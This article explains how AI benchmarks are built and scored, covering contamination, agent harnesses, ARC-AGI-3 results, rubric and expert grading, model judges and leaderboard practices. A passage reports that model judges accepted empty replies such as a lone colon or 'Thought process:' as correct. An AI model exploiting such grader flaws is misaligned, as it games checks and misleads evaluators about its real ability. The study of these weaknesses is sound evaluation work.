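Hiding the test data seemed to make no difference to whether a benchmark became saturated, but the sample had only 4 private benchmarks and 56 public ones. Suppose that secrecy halved a benchmark's chance of being saturated, from 50% to 25%. The expected number of saturated private benchmarks would fall from two to one, and no statistical test could distinguish that drop from chance. Even a firm result would be weak evidence about contamination. A private test set keeps models from learning the answers,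 but it can still become saturated as they get better at the task.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend making tests larger and items harder, replacing questions regularly, and setting rules in advance for when to retire a benchmark. Most of these are repairs that keep the benchmark format.

### Private tests and open-weight models

On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one number. It was the first version to take most of its weight from private data, according to a notice alongside the company's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The weights below come from its methodology page for version 5.0.1.

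| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Private tasks or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | long office projects with many files | 15% | yes |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | change code in open-source projects | 15% | yes |
| AA-Omniscience | answer factual questions without inventing answers | 15% | yes |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | research-level physics | 10% | yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | office workflows across several applications | 5% | yes |
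| Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific work through a command line | 15% | no |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | technical work through a command line | 10% | no |
| HLE-Diamond | expert-level academic questions | 10% | no |
| GDP.pdf | answer questions about long documents | 5% | no |

The private tests add up to 60%. They made up 45% in version 4.3, released in September, and Artificial Analysis said it added them partly to prevent gaming.

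Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them, scored much lower on the new version. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that the gap between the best of them and the overall leader had grown from 3 points to 12. The leader was Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46, though its developer had only announced the release of its weights and had not yet published them. Among models with published weights, the best score was 32, shared by GLM-5.3 and a DeepSeek model. GLM-5.3 had been one of the top two open-weight models on version 4.3, where even the third had scored 42. Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the overall lead with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

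IT之家 takes the wider gap as a sign that developers had tuned open-weight models to public questions, and that the private tests removed the resulting inflation from their scores. That could be right, since a switch to private questions would lower open-weight models' scores more if they had seen more of the old public questions than closed models had.

But harder tasks could widen the gap without any leaks. For example, an old test might have 75 easy tasks and 25 hard ones. If two models solve all the easy tasks, and one solves 15 of the hard tasks while the other solves 12, they score 90% and 87%. On a new test made up entirely of hard tasks of the same kind, they would score 60% and 48%. The gap grows from 3 points to 12, although neither model has changed.

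The individual results fit this second explanation better. IT之家 found the gap most striking on two public tests. On HLE-Diamond, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 37%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 34%. If open-weight models owed their earlier scores mainly to leaked questions, they should have held up best on public tests. Terminal-Bench-Science may be too recent for anyone to have trained on it, but questions from HLE-Diamond's parent exam have been public since January 2025.

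Some open-weight models did well on the private tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, above the 25.7% of Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. In results that Artificial Analysis published with version 4.3, GLM-5.3 scored 62.2% on AutomationBench-AA, and the top model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 68.5%.

Open-weight models were also far behind on hard tests before version 5. Artificial Analysis reported that in April 2026 the best of them were 6 points behind the leader on the index as a whole, about 10 behind on Humanity's Last Exam, which is public, and at least 15 behind on CritPt. Epoch AI, which combines a different set of tests, estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

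None of this rules out contamination, because version 5 changed the tasks, the weights and the share of private data at the same time. To separate the explanations, an evaluator would need tasks written by the same people and divided at random into a public and a private half, and would run the same models on both halves with the same settings. Random division makes the halves equally hard on average. For example, a closed model might score 65% on the public half and 64% on the private half, while an open-weight model scores 60% and 50%. The open-weight model's score drops by 9 points more, and difficulty can't explain that. If both scores instead drop by about the same amount, while the gap between the models widens on the harder tasks in each half, contamination is a poor explanation for the gap. AutomationBench would suit this test, since Artificial Analysis already runs 657 tasks that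 the benchmark's creator, the software company Zapier, has held out from the rest.

The evaluator would also have to keep the private half secret. An evaluator can run an open-weight model on its own machines, but testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting the questions. FutureHouse could dispute the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam only because the questions were public.

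## Agent tasks and the software around the model

Five of the nine tests in version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index give the model tools and let it work through each task in many steps. An agent benchmark of this kind has an environment, tools for acting on it, written instructions, a check at the end, and limits on steps, tokens or time. Evaluators can change most of these parts without changing the model, and doing so may change the score a lot.

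### From a command line to a desktop

Terminal-Bench tests agents that work through a command line. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks in fields such as software engineering, security and scientific computing. Each task has a written instruction, a container (an isolated environment with its own files and programs), a set of tests, and a reference solution that shows one way to complete the task, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

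Suppose the instruction is to get an old program running, and the container holds its source code but lacks a library it needs. The harness sends the instruction to the model, which replies with a command to compile the code. Terminus 2, the agent harness that comes with the benchmark, enters the model's keystrokes in a terminal session that stays open for the whole task, as *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) explains. The compiler stops with an error, so the model installs the library and tries again. After a few more rounds, it marks the task as finished. The tests then run the program on several inputs and compare its output with the correct output.

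These tests check only the result, so they give full credit to an ugly fix that works and none to a fix that is nearly finished. The reference solution proves that the task is possible, and the benchmark's builders can run it to check that the tests accept at least one correct answer. This check wouldn't catch the fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where the tests accepted the official fix but rejected other correct ones.

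Limits on the agent, such as how long it can run, also affect the result. If compiling takes ten minutes and the agent has half an hour, it gets at most three tries. On a slower computer it might get only two, and fail a task that the same model would otherwise have passed.

OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on a desktop, where most tasks involve several applications or websites. Its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that agents take more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original version. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake would finish a 30-step task 74% of the time, but a 250-step task only 8% of the time. Real agents undo some of their mistakes, but this uses up steps, so a tight step limit hurts them most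 on long tasks.

The choice of tools matters just as much. The main official OSWorld 2.0 baselines typically use only the graphical interface. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also gave its agent a command line, where renaming 200 files may take one command instead of hundreds of clicks. A higher score with the command line therefore doesn't show that the model is better. Some tasks require the agent to ask a user for information or permission, and a language model plays the user. In the *LongHorizon-Harness* experiments, the simulated user ran on the same model as the agent, so switching both to another model would also have given the agent a different user.

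### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds reasoning benchmarks, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small puzzle games with no instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. At each turn the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, then presses one of up to five keys, undoes its last move or clicks on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels build on what the agent learned in earlier ones.

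Scores depend on how few actions the agent needs. Let $h$ be roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, and $a$ the number the agent took. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines the score for the level as

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes 20 actions where people took 10 scores 25%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. The total for a game can't exceed 100%.

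The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. But OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games.

To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has taken five times the median human's number of actions on a level. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because an agent that slow could earn at most 4% for the level. But agents play the levels in order, so if stopping an agent ends its game, one that gets stuck on the second of five levels can't score on the last three, which carry 12/15 of the weight. The limit could therefore lower the score of an agent that starts slowly by much more than 4%.

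At launch the best frontier model scored 0.5%. In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 games that it keeps from the public, using two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
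| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Both harnesses present the same games and actions, but they differ in what the model keeps from one turn to the next. Models like Astra reason privately before they reply. With the Standard harness, the model loses this reasoning after each turn and keeps only the notes it put in its reply. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the reasoning, in a form that outsiders can't read. It also uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary.

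The Standard score shows how Astra compares with other models when all of them use the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter score shows how well Astra plays when it uses the memory features its developer designed for it. Neither harness contains hints about the games.

The two best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly changes the score. ARC Prize's policy is to test each configuration once, so "high" may have outscored "max" by chance.

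Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about 55 points more than Sol, so the improvement is real, but the news reports exaggerated it.

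There is a good argument for each harness. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. Astra took good notes, using a compact shorthand it invented for the positions of objects, the rules and its unfinished plans. But a model that works out a rule and doesn't write it down has to work it out again, so the Standard score measures note-taking as well as puzzle-solving. The human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and in that respect the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions under which they set the baseline. With that harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

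### Effort and cost

Running a model at a higher effort setting usually costs more. On AA-Briefcase, the Artificial Analysis test of long office projects, Claude Opus 5 cost $10.41 per task at high effort and $17.79 at maximum, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Its rating, on a scale like the one used in chess, was 1470 at medium effort and 1720 at maximum. By the usual chess formula, the maximum setting would beat the medium one about 81% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was rated 1574, above Opus 5 at medium effort but below it at maximum.

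Part of the extra cost comes from the model taking more turns. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, on its version of GDPval, Claude Sonnet 5 took about six times as many turns at maximum effort as at low effort.

With the Standard harness, however, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 at its highest setting and only 35.2% for $49,791 at its lowest. This is probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer turns, which saves more than the extra reasoning costs.

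More oddly, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Perhaps a model with private reasoning turned off reasons in its visible reply, which the Standard harness carries forward, while at low effort it reasons privately and that reasoning is lost. That would also help explain why the "none" run was the most expensive. ARC Prize doesn't report testing this.

People are still much cheaper at these games. The best Provider Adapter run cost about $342 per game, and ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

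Published costs per task can also mislead buyers. Artificial Analysis divides the total cost of running its index by the number of tasks, whether or not the model succeeded. Someone paying for finished work would care more about the cost per success. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes an experiment in which Astra had to direct robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, at $164.34 per attempt, or about $329 per success. With software that let it send several commands without waiting for another model response, it succeeded in all 10, at $12.72 each. The model and its allowance of calls were the same. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rates precisely, but a drop in cost this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

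### Getting the best out of a model

An evaluator who wants a model's best performance can start with the **prompt**, for example by explaining the tools better or telling the model to check its work. ARC Prize does almost none of this. Its prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to reply. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* tried to improve its agent using 36 of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks and kept the other 53 for the final test, with a similar mix of difficulty in each group.

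Extra tools can change how a model approaches a task. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find its way, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

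Repeated attempts help only when someone can recognise a success. A client who receives ten legal memos may not know which one is right.

Fine-tuning, or further training on example tasks, can bring out an ability that prompting doesn't, for example when a model can solve a problem but keeps using an unfamiliar tool incorrectly. But it can also teach the model something new. If a few dozen examples cause a large jump on different tasks, the model probably had the ability already, but a jump after a million examples doesn't support that conclusion. For this reason, ARC Prize tries to discount scores from models trained on imitations of its games. It suspects that developers, intentionally or not, did something similar with earlier versions of the benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used ARC-AGI's scheme for matching numbers to colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned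 it.

**Safety filters** also lower scores when they block answers. Outside evaluators can't switch them off in a closed model without the developer's help.

In July 2026, OpenAI measured the effect of better elicitation on GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score. ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations instead. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

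OpenAI was testing its own model and stood to benefit from a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support the finding. OpenAI's post doesn't give a separate score for each change, so it's unclear which mattered more.

The result also led to a faulty comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's came from the non-public ones. Sol had scored 7.8% on the non-public games with the official harness.

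### A common harness or the best one for each model

A common harness prevents one developer from scoring higher just because its software is better, but it can suit some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and its own products keep that reasoning. A harness that discards it tests the models in conditions they weren't trained for. In July the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface, without features that Anthropic's interface already offered.

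Letting each developer choose its best harness gives a better idea of what customers can get, but the harness may then contain much of the solution. Researchers at Duke built a harness after studying a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. The harness's designers arguably deserve most of the credit for the 97.1%.

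According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet responded to OpenAI's July results by ruling out custom-made harnesses. He accepted general settings if developers didn't create them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He conceded that this could make comparisons between providers less equal, but considered it acceptable if the settings and cost are clear. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because a developer could design a general feature with the benchmark in mind.

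The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. With provider adapters, GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. On the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to the news report *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with a provider adapter and 49.8% without one. The top scores with adapters are now so close to the maximum that they barely separate the models. Scores on the Standard harness still separate them, although some of the difference may come from how well each model takes notes.

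ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores, each with its harness labelled. That is better than choosing one, because the gap shows how much a model depends on its developer's memory features. ARC Prize's testing policy also requires it to declare any tools, calculate costs from public prices and explain why it left out any effort setting. The policy caps each run at $10,000, but every Astra run in September cost more than that.

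Anyone who publishes an agent's score can make it easier to interpret by following a few rules:

- Name the harness and its version, the effort setting, the tools and the limits on steps, tokens and time.
- Compare models on the same harness, and add each model's best result separately.
- Give the cost and the number of runs next to the score.
- Say how much tuning went into the prompt and harness, and on which tasks.
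- List any tasks that were left out, or that another model answered.
- When a published score changes, say what changed in the test. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI proposed this after OpenAI revised several figures in its Astra announcement.

Even when a comparison discloses its settings, readers may need more data to judge it. In November OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that Astra ran at its "xhigh" setting and Fable at its maximum. Fable's score also covered only 113 of the 122 tasks, because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model. Counting those nine as failures would have lowered Fable's score by about 7% and widened Astra's lead. The cost comparison may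 be unfair to Fable, which might have done nearly as well at a cheaper setting. To check this, readers would need OpenAI to publish both models' scores and costs at every setting.

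## How answers and finished work are graded

Two evaluators who use the same model, harness and settings can still report different scores if they grade differently. Grading methods vary in how much judgement they need. The simplest compare an answer with a key, while others ask users to vote for whichever of two answers they prefer. Methods that need little judgement are inexpensive and consistent, but they only work when someone can define a correct result in advance.

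### Answer keys

An exact-match grader compares the model's final answer with the official answer and marks it right or wrong. It can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, as happened on CORE-Bench. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a set of science problems from OpenAI, includes a chemistry question whose answer begins with furan-2-carbaldehyde. Chemists also call this compound furfural, but a program that compares text would treat the two names as different answers.

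The question comes from the Olympiad half of FrontierScience, which has 100 public problems written by former science Olympiad medallists and coaches. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 decide whether each answer matched the key, so that equivalent answers in a different form would not be marked wrong. GPT-5.2 scored 77% and Gemini 3 Pro 76%.

Grading against an answer key also gives full marks to a lucky guess or to bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, and no marks to a long derivation with a wrong sign in the last line.

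### Tests for code

Code tests run a changed program and return pass or fail. Faulty tests reject some correct fixes, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified. A fix can also pass every test and still not be good enough to use, for example because it duplicates existing code, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something the tests don't cover.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to review 296 fixes written by AI agents for three SWE-bench projects. METR estimated that the maintainers would merge about half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests.

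That estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness. When they reviewed human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted, they said they would merge only 68% of them. If they would merge 34% of the AI fixes, for example, they would be accepting AI fixes half as often as human ones. Without the adjustment, the agents would be marked down for missing a standard that some accepted human work also missed.

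The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer revises a fix after getting a maintainer's comments. METR therefore did not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Rubrics

An essay, a plan or a piece of scientific analysis may have no single answer to match and no program to run. A grader can instead use a rubric, which divides a good answer into items, each worth some points. The grader decides which items the answer satisfies and adds up their points.

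The Research half of FrontierScience has 60 public problems, each graded with a ten-point rubric that covers intermediate steps as well as the conclusion. An answer that scores at least seven points counts as a success. Scientists with a PhD, or working towards one, wrote the problems, each of which should take a researcher at least three to five hours. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 both succeeded 25% of the time, averaged over 30 runs.

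The pass mark affects what this 25% means. Suppose one model earns six points on every problem, while another earns seven on half of them and none on the rest. The first model scores 0% and the second 50%, although the first averages 6 points per problem and the second only 3.5. Wang and colleagues note that others can use the same rubrics with a different pass mark or report average points instead.

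A rubric can also penalise good answers that its author didn't expect. In one physics problem, solvers are told they need only consider the first two harmonics of a plasma wave, and the rubric gives a point for considering only those two. A solver who correctly included a third would apparently lose that point. In a chemistry problem, solvers must explain how chemists can modify a particular ring-shaped molecule and how its properties change. The rubric gives points for one specific synthesis, which the question doesn't name. This resembles the SWE-bench tests that required a function the description never mentioned.

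Wang and colleagues had each problem independently reviewed twice to catch such faults, but they concede that grading with a rubric is less objective than checking a number. They also haven't measured how well people do on the problems. A specialist might score below seven points on some of them with a sound answer that omits something the rubric requires.

OpenAI's *LifeVal* is a benchmark of everyday tasks such as finding childcare, managing money and dealing with government paperwork. OpenAI took its rubrics from users instead of scientists, and released the results on 2 November 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026), OpenAI began with surveys of how people spend their time, then asked 3,995 people what help they most wanted from a personal assistant.

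Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that about 100 users wrote the tasks, the rubrics and the personal background the model would receive. They had to show that they knew what a right answer looked like. Someone proposing a financial planning task, for example, was supposed to have worked with a financial adviser for several years. This is a sensible way to write rubrics for tasks where success depends on what a particular person needs, such as finding a good kindergarten that a parent can reach before work.

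GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The individual results OpenAI published are less representative. They include 93.1% for finding a kindergarten, 90.4% for planning meals for a parent with diabetes and 100% for finding a home that suits a family's budget. ETV Bharat lists five of them, all at least ten points above Astra's average.

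OpenAI says it used LifeVal over the past year to improve its models as well as to measure them, so some of the 31-point rise may be specific to these tasks. IT之家's *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* reports that OpenAI has not released the full task set, the scoring code or margins of error, so outsiders can't easily check this.

*The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), from the company Mercor, shows that a developer can disclose more about such a test without publishing all of it. The test covers shopping, food, gaming and DIY. Mercor keeps the main test hidden, but it published its evaluation software and 80 further cases with their prompts and rubrics, so readers who doubt a score can at least see what sort of answer earns points.

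### Model judges

Human graders are too slow and expensive for thousands of long answers, so evaluators often use a language model instead. The model may grade a single answer against a key or rubric, or pick the better of two answers.

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues measured several biases in language models used as judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They showed the judges the same two answers in both orders, and GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in 23.8%, and usually favoured whichever answer came first. The researchers also padded answers by adding reworded copies of their list items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

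Those models are now very old, and the figures shouldn't be applied to current judges. GPT-4 was already much harder to fool by padding than the other two. But Yulai Zhao and colleagues found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) that several newer models, including GPT-4o, sometimes accepted a reply as correct when it contained only a colon or a phrase such as "Thought process:". The judges had been given the correct answer, so the problem affects even the seemingly simple job of checking whether a reply matches it.

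Small error rates can have a large effect on a difficult test. Suppose 20 out of 100 answers are good, and a judge passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. It will pass 18 good answers and 8 bad ones, for a score of 26%, and nearly a third of the passes will be mistakes. If an evaluator knows both error rates, the true share of good answers is

$$p = \frac{s - b}{g - b}$$

where $s$ is the score, $g$ the share of good answers that the judge passes and $b$ the share of bad ones. Here that gives $(0.26-0.10)/(0.90-0.10)$, or 20%. To estimate the error rates, the evaluator needs people to grade a sample of the same answers.

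The correction fails if the judge grades some models differently from others. A judge might be more lenient towards answers written in its own style, which would help models from the same developer. In FrontierScience, GPT-5 graded itself and its successors as well as models from Anthropic, Google and xAI. Wang and colleagues say its judgements did not differ meaningfully from people's when it used the rubrics. Comparing its judgements with people's separately for each developer's models would show whether this was true for every developer.

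In pairwise comparisons, showing each pair in both orders removes much of the advantage of coming first. It doesn't reduce a preference for long answers, because the same answer is longer in either order.

### Comparison by professionals

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to test models on professional work. It is named after gross domestic product and covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy. OpenAI chose mostly digital occupations with high total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI GDPval* (2025).

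Each task requires a finished piece of work. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) mentions legal briefs and engineering blueprints, while other tasks are more ordinary, such as answering an unhappy customer. Each task's author supplies the request and any reference files, and also completes the task to provide human work for comparison. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation.

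Another expert in the same occupation compares the model's work with a human expert's, without being told which is which, and ranks them or calls a tie. When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 led by winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons, and GPT-5 scored 38.8%. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* wrongly describes these figures as wins alone. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2, again including ties.

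Experts can notice faults that a rubric doesn't cover, but they can also reward appearance. OpenAI thought that Claude did well partly because of its formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Rewarding good layout isn't necessarily an error, since it is part of professional work, but it would be an error if an expert preferred an attractive report because its mistakes were hard to see.

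Experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. To get an idea of what this does to scores, ignore ties and suppose that every pair has a better version, which each expert independently identifies with probability $q$. Two experts agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

so 71% agreement implies that $q$ is about 82%. If a model's work were really better in 90% of pairs, it would win only about 76% of the comparisons. A model whose work was better in 20% of pairs would win about 31%. Disagreement therefore pulls scores towards 50%, and grading more tasks does not correct this. The true effect is probably smaller for very strong or very weak models, because experts should disagree less when one version is plainly better.

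OpenAI also built an automatic grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time. On the same assumptions, it would choose the worse version in about 25% of cases, compared with 18% for a person. Its errors may also all lean the same way, because a single model applies the same biases to every task, while the differing tastes of many experts partly cancel out.

Artificial Analysis runs a version that uses the 220 public tasks, gives models tools and has a language model pick the better of two models' submissions. This version can test a new model within days. But its ratings compare models only with each other, so they can't show whether any model matches a professional. A manager deciding whether to use a model for a task would learn more from the original comparison, even though its graders are noisy.

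### GDPx

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports that OpenAI conceded GDPval covers only a small part of what people do at work. SemiAnalysis, a research company that covers chips and AI, released GDPx as a replacement on 2 November 2026. According to the business site Under30CEO, SemiAnalysis's main criticisms are that GDPval predates modern agents, that the 71% agreement between experts makes its grading unreliable, and that it gives the model all the information it needs in the request, while an employee often has to find it.

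GDPx covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology, trading, software, law and finance. Agents work in simulated workplaces, with a default limit of eight hours per task. In one finance task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to search roughly 2,000 files for the relevant facts.

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | $51.41 |
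| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 |

These figures come from Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). Some fields use pass-or-fail grading and others award partial scores, according to Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*. The total is averaged over three attempts, with each field weighted equally, so it isn't the share of tasks completed. Tamindir and Under30CEO both read it that way when they say the best agent completed 12% of the work.

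Law and finance also pull the average down. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Claude Opus 5.5, which scored zero in both, averaged about 14.7% over the other nine fields. The law tasks may be too hard, or the grading may reject acceptable work. Having lawyers do the same tasks under the same grading would help show which.

SemiAnalysis says that safety filters also lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and that Astra would rank first if the cybersecurity, biology and alignment fields were excluded. It attributes Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in biology partly to looser filters. Where possible, the models ran in their developers' own software, such as Claude Code for Opus and Codex for Astra.

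The criticism that GDPval supplies all the context is fair, and searching through 2,000 files is a better test of finding context, which is part of office work. The criticism about expert agreement is weaker, because although a fixed check always gives the same verdict on the same work, someone still had to decide what counts as acceptable. If two lawyers would disagree about a contract, a check written by one of them applies only that lawyer's standard.

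SemiAnalysis sells research subscriptions and advisory work, according to AI Engineer's *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research*. On its *InferenceX* site, SemiAnalysis lists OpenAI and Meta among the users of its hardware benchmark data. GDPx still ranked both companies' models behind those of Anthropic and Google. The 14 businesses that supplied the tasks have a more direct interest, because they sell training data to AI developers. A developer whose model scores zero in law is a likely customer for legal training data. This is a reason to have independent experts check the tasks, though it doesn't show that any tasks are faulty.

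### Votes by users

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, lets anyone enter a request and read answers from two anonymous models. The user votes for one or calls a tie, and only then sees which models wrote them. The site turns millions of these votes into ratings. For models A and B with ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected chance that A wins is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If model A has a rating of 1450 and model B has 1350, A should win about 64% of their contests. With a lead of 35 points, it should win only about 55%. The software chooses the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes, so two models can be compared even if voters have rarely judged them against each other. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change the predicted win rates.

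Votes capture preferences that an answer key can't, such as a preference for clear explanations. But most voters won't check a citation or run a program, and they may prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious right one. Voters are also self-selected and choose their own questions. Prolific, which recruits people for research, tries to avoid these problems by paying a representative sample of about 500 participants to do six set tasks with six anonymous models. Participants rate qualities such as helpfulness and trustworthiness separately. This sample represents the public better, but the ratings still measure how people feel about an answer, and Prolific has a commercial interest in evaluations that use its participants.

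In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues criticised LMArena for letting a few large developers test many unreleased versions of their models privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be expected to be about 20 points too high by chance.

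The paper also found that large developers received far more of the site's data. It estimated that Google received 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When the researchers trained a small model with more of this data, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of questions taken from the site and graded by a model judge, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

LMArena's operators replied that any developer could submit models for private testing and that they published a rating only for the version a developer released. They disputed the figures on open models. They also pointed out that the training experiment used Arena-Hard, not the votes, so it did not show that the gain would be the same on the leaderboard.

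The operators are right about the last point, but the experiment still makes it likely that data from the site helps a developer please its voters. The effect of private testing depends largely on whether the published rating includes votes from the private contest. If it does, some of the luck that helped the winning model there also raises its published rating. Using only new votes removes that luck, but a developer with 27 attempts can still find the style that voters like best.

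Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation to LMArena, where it ranked second in April 2025. The version Meta released to the public ranked around 32nd when LMArena added it. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked for the competing developer Cohere, wanted LMArena to limit private variants and publish all of the variants' scores. LMArena's operators refused to publish the scores, saying that outsiders could not test an unreleased model.

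## From single results to scores and combined indices

Even when nobody disputes the grading, a score depends partly on which questions happened to be on the test. Another set of equally hard questions would have given a slightly different number. The standard error estimates the typical size of this difference. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

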